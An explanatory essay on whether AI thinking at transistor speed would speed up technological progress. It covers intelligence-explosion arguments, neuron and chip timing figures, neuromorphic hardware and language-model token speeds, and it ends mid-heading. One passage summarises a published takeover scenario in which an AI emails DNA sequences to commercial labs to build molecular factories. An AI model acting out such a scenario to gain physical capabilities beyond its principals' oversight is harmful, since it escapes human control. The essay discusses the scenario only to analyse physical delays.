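# How fast can technology advance when machines think faster than people? Computing speed, physical bottlenecks and the intelligence explosion

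## What is the argument from fast computers to fast progress?

Transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, switch about ten million times as often as neurons, or nerve cells, fire. Since the 1980s several engineers, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) would therefore speed up science and technology enormously once it could do the work of human researchers, perhaps packing centuries of research into a year. Critics answer that the pace of progress depends on laboratories, factories and institutions, which faster computers don't speed up. The dispute matters most for the idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, compressing years of AI progress into months or less.

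The argument has no canonical statement. Put together from its main sources, it has five steps, and each faces its own test.

1. Electronic parts are far faster than neurons. This is a matter of measurement: how much faster is a transistor than a neuron?
2. A machine doing the same thinking as a person could therefore finish it sooner. Engineers already build AI systems from the fast parts, so one can ask how fast present systems think.
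3. Research is mostly thinking. Two questions bear on this: what a researcher would gain from thinking a thousand times faster while the rest of the work stayed slow, and how far thinking can replace experiments and trials.
4. So technology would advance at machine speed. Much of technology consists of physical things, which makes it important how fast factories, robots and power supply could multiply.
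5. Part of that technology is better machines, which closes a loop. Can a self-improving process keep getting faster? How fast can AI research run once AI does it, and how long does it take to make better chips?

Without the loop, the argument supports only a single jump in the pace of progress, not a continuing rise. If machines did all research a thousand times as fast as people, technology would advance a thousand times as fast and then stay at that pace. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, similarly distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup. His example of a speedup is a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computer emulations of scanned human brains do the work. The economy in that model doubles in a matter of months, though no worker is smarter than a person.

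The argument depends heavily on the word "mostly" in the third step. If a tenth of research time is spent waiting for something that does not speed up, even infinitely fast thinking would make research only ten times as fast.

### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument is the loop in which machines design better machines. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good (1965) reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky notes that many people have since questioned this conclusion. Ord (2026),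 in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes explicit what Good left implicit, that the process can repeat, with the first system creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on.

Good's reasoning does not depend on speed at all. A machine that thought more slowly than its designers, but much better, would satisfy it.

Speed became part of the argument in the 1980s, when the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff included it in a 1985 mathematical model. A year later K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology (the proposal to build things with molecule-sized machines), described in *Engines of Creation* engineering systems that would work a million times faster than people.

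The boldest version came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later a leading writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" online on 18 November of that year. Its starting point was the familiar trend by which computing speed doubles every two years. Those are two years of work by researchers, the essay argued, so once the researchers are themselves computers, speed will double every two *subjective* years, meaning two years' worth of thinking at the machine's own pace. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the result. The first doubling comes two years after AI reaches human equivalence, the next one year later, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to a finite sum:

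2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, on this reasoning, computing speed is infinite.

When Yudkowsky posted the same argument to a futurist mailing list the day before the announcement, Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power doubles every two subjective years. The second point is the more serious objection to a claim about speed. Suppose researchers spend one year of each two-year doubling thinking and the other building and testing equipment. If faster machines shorten only the thinking, ten doublings take about twelve years instead of about four, and no doubling takes less than a year. The essay's arithmetic doesn't rule this out; Yudkowsky simply assumed that researchers spent both years thinking. He later marked the essay obsolete, and Chalmers notes that his later work does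 not endorse the argument from hardware trends.

Yudkowsky did keep the conclusion about timescales, at least as a position worth stating. His post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007) separates a core claim, which is Good's loop, from a strong claim, which adds that technological progress "drops into the characteristic timescale of transistors" rather than that of neurons. The post attributes this drop to smarter-than-human minds and nanotechnology. Nanotechnology is a large addition, because fast minds account only for fast designs, and turning those designs into technology at the same rate requires an equally fast way of making things.

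The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fast mind its usual name, "speed superintelligence", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Such a mind can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the definition that EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* takes from the book. Bostrom's simplest example is an emulated brain on fast hardware. In the passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation at ten thousand times human speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one at a million times does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. These figures are about right, since four hours at the first speed gives four and a half years of unbroken thought, and eight hours at the second gives a little over nine hundred years. Bostrom also says that a fast mind would watch a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for several hours, which is too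 long. A cup takes a little under half a second to fall a metre, which would seem like an hour and a quarter at ten thousand times human speed.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument's first two steps in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They allow a thousand transistor operations for each neural spike and still find that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a human. They present this as a point about what physics permits, not as an estimate of what it takes to simulate a neuron. The same caution applies to Drexler's factor of a million and Bostrom's examples, since none of these factors comes from timing a working AI system.

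### Two kinds of fast, and two clocks

Writers on this subject usually give speedups in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). An airliner is a little over two orders of magnitude faster than a person on foot. Bostrom's examples involve speedups of four and six orders of magnitude.

"Fast" has two meanings that are easily confused. Serial speed is how quickly one chain of steps runs when each step must wait for the one before. Throughput is how much work gets done per second across all the chains running at once. Adding lanes to a busy motorway lets more cars through each hour, but it doesn't raise the speed limit.

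The distinction applies to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. To produce a token, the model makes a forward pass, which is one run of data through all the layers of its neural network. In the usual design, each new token depends on the ones before it, so the passes for a single answer must run one after another. A company can raise its throughput by adding chips and serve a million users at once, but each user still waits for one chain of passes to finish. The second step of the argument concerns this chain of passes.

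Wall-clock time is time measured by an outside clock, not by the amount of thinking done. A chess player sped up tenfold could put ten minutes of thought into a move in one minute of wall-clock time. In Yudkowsky's 1996 series, every doubling takes two years of the machines' own time, so for them the pace is constant, while in wall-clock time the doublings come faster and faster. Hutter (2012), in *Can intelligence explode*, discusses how participants in such a process and human observers might experience it differently.

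Outside events can also seem very slow to a fast mind. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes an intelligence explosion in which an AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver in seventy-two hours, and uses the proteins they send back to build molecular factories. Yudkowsky offers this scenario as an example of very fast change, but the AI still has to wait for a physical delivery. For a mind running ten thousand times faster than a person, seventy-two hours is about eighty-two years of thinking time.

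AI research has slow steps of its own. A training run, the computation that produces a new AI model, now often takes months. Before committing to one, researchers test ideas on a smaller scale, and the computing power they use for this is called experimental compute. Researchers who thought a thousand times faster would come up with ideas sooner, but their experiments would not run any faster, and if experimental compute were scarce, untested ideas would pile up.

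Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People describe a takeoff as "hard" or "soft", and LessWrong's *intelligence explosion*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum where much of this debate took place, distinguishes the two only by speed. A capabilities takeoff concerns the AI itself, while an impact takeoff concerns its effect on the world. An AI that could design a much better aircraft overnight might be well into a capabilities takeoff while airlines kept flying their old planes for years.

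### Faster, more numerous, or better at thinking

A workforce of machines could outdo a human one in three ways. Katja Grace's reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence 5* (2014), illustrate them with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Bostrom calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence. The comparison of transistors with neurons directly supports only the first. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines the collective kind as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better.

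Adding more researchers is a poor substitute for faster thinking when the steps of a task depend on one another. If a problem needs ten years of consecutive thought, one researcher running a thousand times faster than normal finishes it in under four days. A thousand researchers at normal speed do just as much thinking per day, but they need ten years if they cannot divide the problem up. Grace adds that groups lose time to communication, and concludes that a comparable fast mind can do anything a collective can do, at least as well. She considers one possible exception, that a group brings more varied knowledge and approaches, but mostly dismisses it because a single fast system could try different approaches at different times. That seems right in principle, though it assumes the system can drop its own habits of thought, which people find hard to do.

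People disagree about whether adding researchers helps even when the work can be divided. One commenter on Grace's notes claimed, based on four lists of significant advances, that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. On those figures, adding scientists did not increase the rate of advances. The analysis does not appear in the thread, and other readers objected that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. If they are right, a single very fast researcher would run into the same problem.

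Better thinking is the hardest of the three to quantify. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that merely runs faster does not count as more intelligent. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) count both as routes to greater intelligence but expect them to differ in difficulty. They call faster hardware the "more mundane and reliable" route, whereas deeper thought may run into fundamental limits that nobody yet understands. In Grace's summary of Bostrom, each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a merely fast mind might use its extra time to work out how to build a better one.

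Each way of outdoing people has its own kind of explosion. Good's is an explosion in the quality of thinking. Chalmers calls Yudkowsky's series of doublings a "speed explosion" and points out that either explosion could happen without the other. He credits Solomonoff with discussing a "population explosion" of artificial researchers, and some recent models are closest to this idea. Ord observes that these models hold the AI's ability at the level of a human researcher and let its computational efficiency grow, so that the same chips do the work of more and more researchers. He suggests calling this a "labour explosion". He also regards such a model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could at any point work on raising their own intelligence as well.

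## How much faster is a transistor than a neuron?

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse. The spike travels down the axon, a long fibre leading out of the cell, to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. People usually compare transistors with neurons by dividing the number of times a transistor can switch in a second by the number of spikes a neuron can fire in a second. That ratio is about ten million, but comparing other timings gives ratios from about one million to several hundred million.

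### Timing the parts

Neurons in the mammalian cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire a few spikes a second on average, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). Spikes depend on ion channels, tiny protein valves that take time to open and close. According to *Ultrasound pulse repetition frequency preferentially activates different neuron populations*, this generally limits firing to a couple of hundred spikes a second. Some specialised cells fire faster. *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* reports a highest average rate of 338 spikes a second and a highest momentary rate of 453 in recordings from human brain tissue.

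A neuron that fires twice a second can still react quickly and time each spike precisely. Zheng and Meister cite optic nerve fibres that mark the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond, and *Ultrafast population coding and axo-somatic compartmentalization* discusses groups of cortical neurons whose combined response takes less than a millisecond. A millisecond is therefore a fairer figure for the brain's fastest steps than the average gap between spikes.

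A signal takes about half a millisecond to a millisecond to cross a synapse, by the usual textbook figure. The crossing is chemical, so the sending cell has to release a transmitter and the receiving cell's receptors have to open. *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem* lists both steps among those that must be quick in a fast synapse. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* gives speeds of up to 100 metres a second for spikes along an axon and roughly half the speed of light for signals in wires.

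A processor's clock is a regular signal that keeps its circuits in step. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, have clocks of 1.4 to 1.8 gigahertz (billions of cycles a second), according to Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* and the discussion beneath it. One commenter there puts the physical limit of ordinary chips at around 5 gigahertz. Single transistors are faster than the clock, because a signal typically passes through ten or twenty logic gates (small groups of transistors) in each cycle. A cycle at 5 gigahertz lasts 200 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so each gate takes about 10 to 20 picoseconds.

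| | Brain | Electronics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rate | a few spikes a second (Zheng and Meister) | 1.4 to 1.8 billion cycles a second in GPUs (Erdil) | about 500 million |
| Peak rate | 453 spikes a second measured in human cortex (*Firing Frequency Maxima*); about 1,000 as an upper figure (Cannell) | about 5 billion cycles a second (Erdil's commenter) | 5 to 11 million |
| Delay at one junction | 0.5 to 1 millisecond per synapse (textbook figure) | 10 to 20 picoseconds per gate (estimated from the clock) | 25 to 100 million |
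| Signal speed | up to 100 metres a second (Cannell) | about 150,000 kilometres a second (Cannell) | 1.5 million |

Processor clock speeds have changed little in twenty years. Desktop processors ran at nearly 4 gigahertz in 2005 and reach 5 or 6 today. Before 2005, a transistor's power use fell in proportion to its area as it shrank, so engineers could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) notes that this rule, called Dennard scaling, has increasingly failed beyond the 65-nanometre generation of chips. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues, 2024) dates that generation to 2005. Since then, chips have improved mostly by doing more at once.

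### From ten million to ten thousand

The 10,000-fold figure from Yudkowsky and Soares rests on peak rates in round numbers. A transistor that switches a billion times a second outpaces a neuron that fires a hundred times a second by

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000,000

Allowing 1,000 switches in a row for each spike then leaves

10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

*How smart could a superintelligence get?* gives a hundred spikes a second as the limit for even the fastest neurons, but this is too low, since the human recordings reach 453. Using that rate lowers the final answer to about 2,200. A billion switches a second is also low for a fast processor, and also assuming a 5-gigahertz clock raises the answer to about 11,000. The allowance of 1,000 affects the result much more than either of these changes.

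To justify it, Yudkowsky and Soares start from a very crude brain model in which each neuron is either firing or not, and fixed circuits compute which fire next. Such a device would run at transistor speed, but it could not learn, and they accept that it probably could not do a brain's work. They then imagine a spike whose strength varies as it passes through 999 interactions, each affecting the next. A thousand switches in a row would be enough to represent this.

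This allowance covers only passing on a spike, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no consensus on how many transistors that computation would take, but they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain were well over a thousand switches long.

The calculation is reasonable as a bound on what physics permits, which is how they intend it. They also make the stronger claim that digital minds could be overwhelmingly faster "using only computing hardware that already exists in 2025". This follows from their assumptions if "hardware" means transistors, but not if it means the AI computers on sale in 2025, because engineers built those to handle many requests at once. Erdil objects to the claim in this second sense, and he estimates that a language model on a GPU runs at a speed not far from human reading speed.

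### How long is the chain?

A spike surely involves much more computation than the flip of a switch, as critics of the calculation often point out. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, puts the number of connections per neuron at about 10,000. In the simplest useful model, a neuron multiplies each input by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and fires if the total passes a threshold. That takes about 20,000 arithmetic operations, each of which needs many transistors.

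But extra computation slows thought only if it has to happen in series. A chip with enough circuits could do all 10,000 multiplications at once, then add the results in pairs, halving how many remain each round, until one number is left after fourteen rounds. With the multiplication and the final comparison, the chain is sixteen operations long. Even at ten clock cycles per operation, it takes 160 cycles, well under the allowance of 1,000. Real neurons are more complicated than this model, and it's unclear how much of the complication matters for thought. But unless it consists of long chains of dependent steps, a bigger machine could handle it without running slower.

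Erdil prefers to compare total arithmetic, and by that measure the chip's advantage over the brain disappears. He puts the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the same as one H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, though the brain uses 20 watts and the chip uses 700. On those figures, a brain running 10,000 times faster would need a machine with the arithmetic of 10,000 H100s, which would draw 7 megawatts and have to exchange data with little delay.

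Feldman observed that people react, over a wide range of tasks, in a few hundred milliseconds, which is about 100 times the switching time of a neuron. The brain's work between seeing a signal and responding must therefore fit into about 100 consecutive steps. Feldman used this "100-step rule" to argue that the brain cannot work like a conventional computer, which would need far more steps. The rule also supports the case for fast machine thought, because it shows that much perception and judgement takes only a short chain of steps. Suppose a reaction takes 300 milliseconds and 100 steps, and a machine needs 1,000 switches in series for each step. At a billion switches a second, the machine finishes in a tenth of a millisecond, 3,000 times faster than the person.

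A commenter on Erdil's post made a similar count but allowed less time for each step. After subtracting the time signals spend in the nerves, the commenter found time for a little under 200 layers of neurons firing in turn, and allowed specialised hardware ten clock cycles for each layer. At the H100's clock rate, that hardware would respond about 250,000 times faster than a person. The estimates of 3,000 and 250,000 for the same reaction differ almost entirely because of what they assume about a single step. Feldman also stated the rule only for simple behaviours. Proving a theorem may take hours, and an hour is long enough for more than a million neural steps.

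Zheng and Meister approached human speed from the other end, by measuring what people produce. A skilled typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. Other tasks give similar figures:

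- A blindfolded speedcuber took in the state of a Rubik's cube, about 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second.
- A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds absorbed about 18 bits a second.
- Reading and recognising objects score highest, at 28 to 50 bits a second.

The senses, meanwhile, take in about a billion bits a second.

The estimate of 10 bits a second counts only the information that changes the outcome of a task, so a computer that handles a billion bits a second is not thinking a hundred million times faster than a person. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the estimate counts which key a person presses but not how hard. It also excludes the work the brain did to choose the key. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), called the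 findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, also describes the limit as one on conscious thought.

The estimate is more useful for what it suggests about how people think. Zheng and Meister point out that the senses process thousands of things in parallel, whereas conscious thought seems to follow one strand at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Human deliberation is serial, and both its parts and its output are slow. A machine might improve on it by running one strand faster or by following many at once. Zheng and Meister expect machines to excel at every human task simply because computing power doubles every two years. But clock rates have been nearly flat, so that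 growth has mostly helped machines follow many strands.

### Heat, memory and distance

Cannell argues that brains are slow because speed takes energy. He calculates that even at the very low voltages the brain uses, a digital circuit could switch about a thousand times faster than neurons do, but its energy use would rise in proportion to its speed. *The Limits of Intelligence*, in Scientific American, reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes spikes travel only about 40 per cent faster. Thinner axons would let neurons sit closer together, but an axon narrower than about 150 to 200 nanometres has so few ion channels that one opening by accident can set off a false spike.

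A machine as energy-efficient as the brain would also need more power to run faster. Cannell takes 1 kilohertz as the brain's top speed and 10 watts as its power. At a megahertz, a thousand times faster, an equivalent machine would need 10 kilowatts, about what fourteen H100s draw. At a gigahertz it would need 10 megawatts, and if it were the size of a brain it would be hotter than the surface of the sun. Its builders could spread it out to cool it, but signals would then need more energy and more time to travel along the longer wires.

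Another of Erdil's commenters thinks there is plenty of room for higher speeds. A processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, 100,000 times the brain's hundredth of a watt, and chip designers usually use extra power to run the clock faster. But this comparison overstates the processor's advantage, because it counts only a millimetre-thick layer of silicon. Chips are flat so that large heatsinks and fans can cool them, and nobody can stack them into a solid block and run them at that power.

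Moving data is a more immediate problem for today's machines. In a brain, each synapse both stores and uses a connection's strength. A GPU keeps most connection strengths in separate memory a few centimetres away. Cannell estimates that reading a brain's worth of them once would take about 3 kilojoules, so running the network at only 100 steps a second would take 300 kilowatts. Fetching data also takes time. For the A100, a GPU from 2020, Erdil gives about 30 clock cycles for a fetch from the nearest on-chip memory and 200 to 350 for a fetch from the next nearest. Three to five of the slower fetches would use up the allowance of 1,000 clock cycles per spike.

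One way to avoid this is to give every connection its own circuit and store the connection's number there. A commenter proposed this to Erdil and claimed that it would run one to two million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that a brain-scale network might need 10¹⁵ multiplying circuits, which would cover about 2 square kilometres at the H100's density. Light takes about 3.3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a single clock could not synchronise such a chip at much more than 300 kilohertz. The commenter had put the brain at 1 kilohertz, so the speedup would be not much more than 300.

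The commenter answered that instead of one chip, designers would use something like 10,000 smaller ones, each with its own fast clock, connected by optical links. They would also pipeline the work, so that each circuit starts on its next input as soon as it finishes the last. Erdil replied that the delay for each token would be much the same.

Erdil is right that pipelining raises throughput but doesn't shorten a single chain of thought. But his limit assumes that a signal crosses the whole machine at every step, which a sensible layout would avoid. Signals also take time to cross a brain. A spike needs at least a millisecond to travel ten centimetres, while a signal would cross a machine a kilometre wide in 3 to 7 microseconds, which is still 150 to 300 times quicker. In a machine ten metres wide, the advantage would be 15,000 times or more. The machine's size is also uncertain. Zheng and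 Meister put the number of synapses at about 10¹⁴, a tenth of Erdil's number of circuits, which would raise his limit to nearly a megahertz.

### Neuron models that outrun neurons

Engineers have built chips that imitate networks of neurons, known as neuromorphic hardware, and some run faster than real neurons. They provide a partial test of the arithmetic above. In the BrainScaleS systems at Heidelberg University, each model neuron is an analog circuit whose voltage changes much as a real neuron's does, only faster. All the circuits run at once, so a larger network doesn't run more slowly.

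Schmidt and colleagues ran the first version, BrainScaleS-1, at 10,000 times biological speed, coincidentally the same factor that Yudkowsky and Soares reached. In 53 minutes it simulated more than a year of biological time. The simulated network represented a small patch of cortex, but with 7,712 neurons instead of about 80,000 and less than a hundredth of the synapses. Schmidt and colleagues checked only that its pattern of firing stayed realistic; the network did not learn or perform a task. Because setup takes time, changing the settings and simulating ten seconds of biological time took about ten real seconds, so runs that short were no faster than biology.

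The successor, BrainScaleS-2, runs about 1,000 times faster than biology, which is fast enough to be useful for processing signals from the outside world. In *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (2026), it located sounds from tiny differences in their arrival time at two ears. Each chip holds only 512 neurons, so larger networks need many chips. In *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) measured a delay of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds when a spike travels between chips, and they treat this delay as the most important thing to improve. For a network running 1,000 times faster than biology, the delay is equivalent to about a millisecond in a brain, which is tolerable. At 10,000 times, it would be equivalent to about ten milliseconds, which is as long as many neurons take to respond to their inputs. Ilmberger and Schemmel note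 that users can reduce the speed if the delay causes trouble.

Digital machines have simulated the full patch of cortex, but at lower speeds. Senk and colleagues reviewed a decade of attempts to simulate all the neurons and synapses under one square millimetre of cortex, about 100,000 neurons. In 2014, one second of biological time took several minutes to simulate. By 2023, a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips ran the model twenty times faster than real time. Communication again limits further speedup. The simulation has to update every tenth of a millisecond of biological time, which at 100 times real speed leaves one microsecond per update. A single message over a modern link between computers takes half of that. Senk and colleagues still consider 100 times plausible for specialised hardware. Larger models are much slower, and a simulation of 32 areas of a macaque monkey's visual system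 runs far below real time.

These networks are far smaller than a human brain, which has about a million times as many neurons as the square-millimetre model. BrainScaleS-1 uses up to 12 nanojoules each time a spike reaches a synapse. If each of a brain's 10¹⁴ synapses handled one spike a second, hardware like this would draw 1.2 megawatts at biological speed and 12 gigawatts at 10,000 times that speed, the output of about a dozen large nuclear reactors. The wafer uses a manufacturing process from 1999, so newer chips should need less energy. To match biology, they would have to use 16,000 to 630,000 times less than the wafer, based on the range of 19 to 760 femtojoules that Senk and colleagues give for biology.

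## How fast do present AI systems think?

A chip running a language model goes through more than a billion clock cycles a second, but most language models write only a few dozen tokens a second. Each token normally takes a forward pass through perhaps a hundred layers. In each layer the chip multiplies large matrices (tables of numbers), and the next layer cannot start until the result is ready.

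Erdil worked out how long this takes on an A100 in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. One clock cycle on that chip lasts 0.7 nanoseconds. Starting an operation and fetching its data take far longer, so even the smallest matrix multiplication needs about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to make good use of the chip needs about 100. A typical model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must run one after the other. A forward pass therefore takes

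100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds

which allows 50 tokens a second. Each token takes about 28 million clock cycles.

The 100 microseconds in this calculation assumes a chip that wastes little of its capacity. An operator willing to leave most of the circuits idle could split the work into much smaller multiplications. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 steps would take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens a second, before counting delays from splitting the model between chips. So 50 tokens a second is closer to a commercial limit than a physical one. Erdil used it to explain why nobody served language models much faster, but that soon changed. In July 2024 the software developer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that the chip company Groq was running a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at 330 tokens a second, and one with 8 billion at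 1,050.

### The fastest systems

Groq's main rival in fast chips is Cerebras, which makes each processor from a whole wafer, a disc of silicon the size of a dinner plate that other manufacturers cut into many chips. Willison recorded Cerebras running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 450 tokens a second in August 2024 and at 2,000 by the end of October. Most of that gain presumably came from software, since two months is very little time for new hardware.

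In May 2026 Cerebras began running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. VentureBeat (2026) reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured it at 981 tokens a second. That was 6.7 times as fast as the fastest GPU service and 23 times as fast as the median service, which implies speeds of about 146 and 43 tokens a second for those services. The median service was still roughly as fast as Erdil had calculated two years earlier. Kimi is easier to run fast than its size suggests because it is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters (32 billion in Kimi's case) for each token.

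Smaller models run faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of a programming model, passed 1,200 tokens a second in February 2026, according to Willison. The same month, the Canadian start-up Taalas reached 17,000 tokens a second with a chip that has the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 built into its circuits. Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, gives up to 3,431 for Groq's hardware on Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Cerebras claims more than 4,400 for its newest system on GPT-OSS-120B, a figure that Nakamura (2026) discusses in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots*.

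None of these is among the most capable models. For those, the best guide is *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a post on Cerebras's own site. It puts OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras wafers in August 2026, 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That implies about 68 tokens a second for Fable 5, whose successor now ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI has since extended the Ultrafast service to newer models. In October it offered GPT-6.1 Sol at up to eight times the standard speed (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版*, 2026), and it widened access again when it launched GPT-6.2 in November (Keverenge, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

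The leading models today run at between tens of tokens a second and the high hundreds, depending on what the customer pays. Gimlet, a cloud firm that uses Cerebras hardware, aims for 3,000 tokens a second (Lagonsin 2026, *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*).

### Why more chips stop helping

A company can't make a calculation arbitrarily fast by splitting each multiplication among more and more chips, because speed depends on more than arithmetic. Erdil (2025) built a mathematical model that explains this limit in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

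Memory bandwidth is one limit on speed, because a GPU has to read the model's parameters for every forward pass. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second. A single H100 would therefore take 42 milliseconds to read the parameters for each token, even if it had room for the whole model. Splitting the parameters among N chips divides that time by N.

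The chips then have to combine their partial results after every multiplication, before any of them can continue. Erdil counts four such exchanges in each of the model's 80 layers, and estimates that each takes 2 × (√N − 1) microseconds, since more chips have to take part as N grows. Added up, the time per token in milliseconds is

42 ÷ N + 0.64 × (√N − 1)

Each token takes about 6.5 milliseconds with 8 chips and about 4.3 with 26. With 100 chips, the time rises to 6.2 milliseconds because the extra chips add more time for exchanges than they save on reading. The highest speed is 234 tokens a second with 26 chips, and adding more H100s reduces it.

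That simple version slightly overstates the hardware's speed because it leaves out the fixed delay in starting each exchange of data. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of the same work, gives an example in which eight linked H100s take 30 microseconds to combine their results even when the data is a single byte. If there were no such delays, each doubling of the cost per token could quadruple the speed, without limit.

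The formula implies that, for models that use all their parameters on every token, speed falls roughly with the square root of size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. Speed rises only with the cube root, roughly, of the rate at which chips read memory. Groq's chips read memory about 24 times as fast as an H100, which implies a speedup of about 2.9 times. In 2024 Groq was two to three times as fast as the best GPU service.

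Newer generations of GPU do not help much either. Erdil compares how fast three generations of Nvidia GPU, the V100, A100 and H100, can run Llama 3 70B when cost is ignored. They reach 105, 132 and 152 tokens a second. A single chain of thought is therefore only 45 per cent faster on the H100 than on the V100, although the H100 can do several times as much arithmetic per second.

Wafer-sized chips do better because they shorten both delays. Each Cerebras wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory next to the circuits that use it. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) shows how the company would lay out Kimi K3, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.5 terabytes, or 16 gigabytes for each of 93 layers. One or two whole layers fit on a wafer, so 59 wafers hold the model, and only the intermediate results travel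 between wafers. Cerebras claims 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second for models of this size, or 0.5 to 1 millisecond per token. Each hop between wafers takes about 2 microseconds, so going through all 59 takes about 0.12 milliseconds of that time.

Taalas's chip doesn't read the parameters from memory, because they are part of its circuit. It can therefore run only the model built into it, Llama 3.1, which was already nineteen months old when the chip appeared. The chip also stores its parameters in three and six bits, where sixteen is common. Willison notes that the company itself calls this aggressive.

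Models write more slowly as texts get longer. A model stores data on every token so far and reads all of it to produce each new one. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that a text of 100,000 tokens requires reading 36 gigabytes of stored data per new token. Once more than seven users have texts that long, reading this data takes longer than reading the model's parameters. This matters for research, where one would want to speed up long chains of thought.

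### Several tokens at once

The formula above assumes one forward pass per token, but the fastest services use speculative decoding to get several tokens from each pass. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model then checks the draft in one pass, keeps everything before the first token it rejects, and replaces that token with one of its own. Erdil gives the rule for rejecting tokens, which ensures that the text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, so quality does not suffer.

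The gain depends on how often the small model guesses right. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability 0.8 and the draft is five tokens long, a pass yields on average

(1 − 0.8⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens

In Erdil's model, drafting at that acceptance rate doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second and raises its cost by only about an eighth.

Time per token is therefore not the same as time per pass. Cerebras uses speculative decoding for Kimi K2.6. If each pass yielded an average of 3.4 tokens, 981 tokens a second would mean about 290 passes a second, each lasting more than three milliseconds. Treating the token rate as the rate of the machine's thinking steps would then overstate their speed more than threefold.

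In "diffusion" models, the number of tokens produced depends even less on the number of passes. These models start with a blank or scrambled passage and refine many tokens together over several rounds. Willison measured Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens a second in May 2025, though Google compared the model's quality to that of one of the company's cheapest models.

### What speed costs

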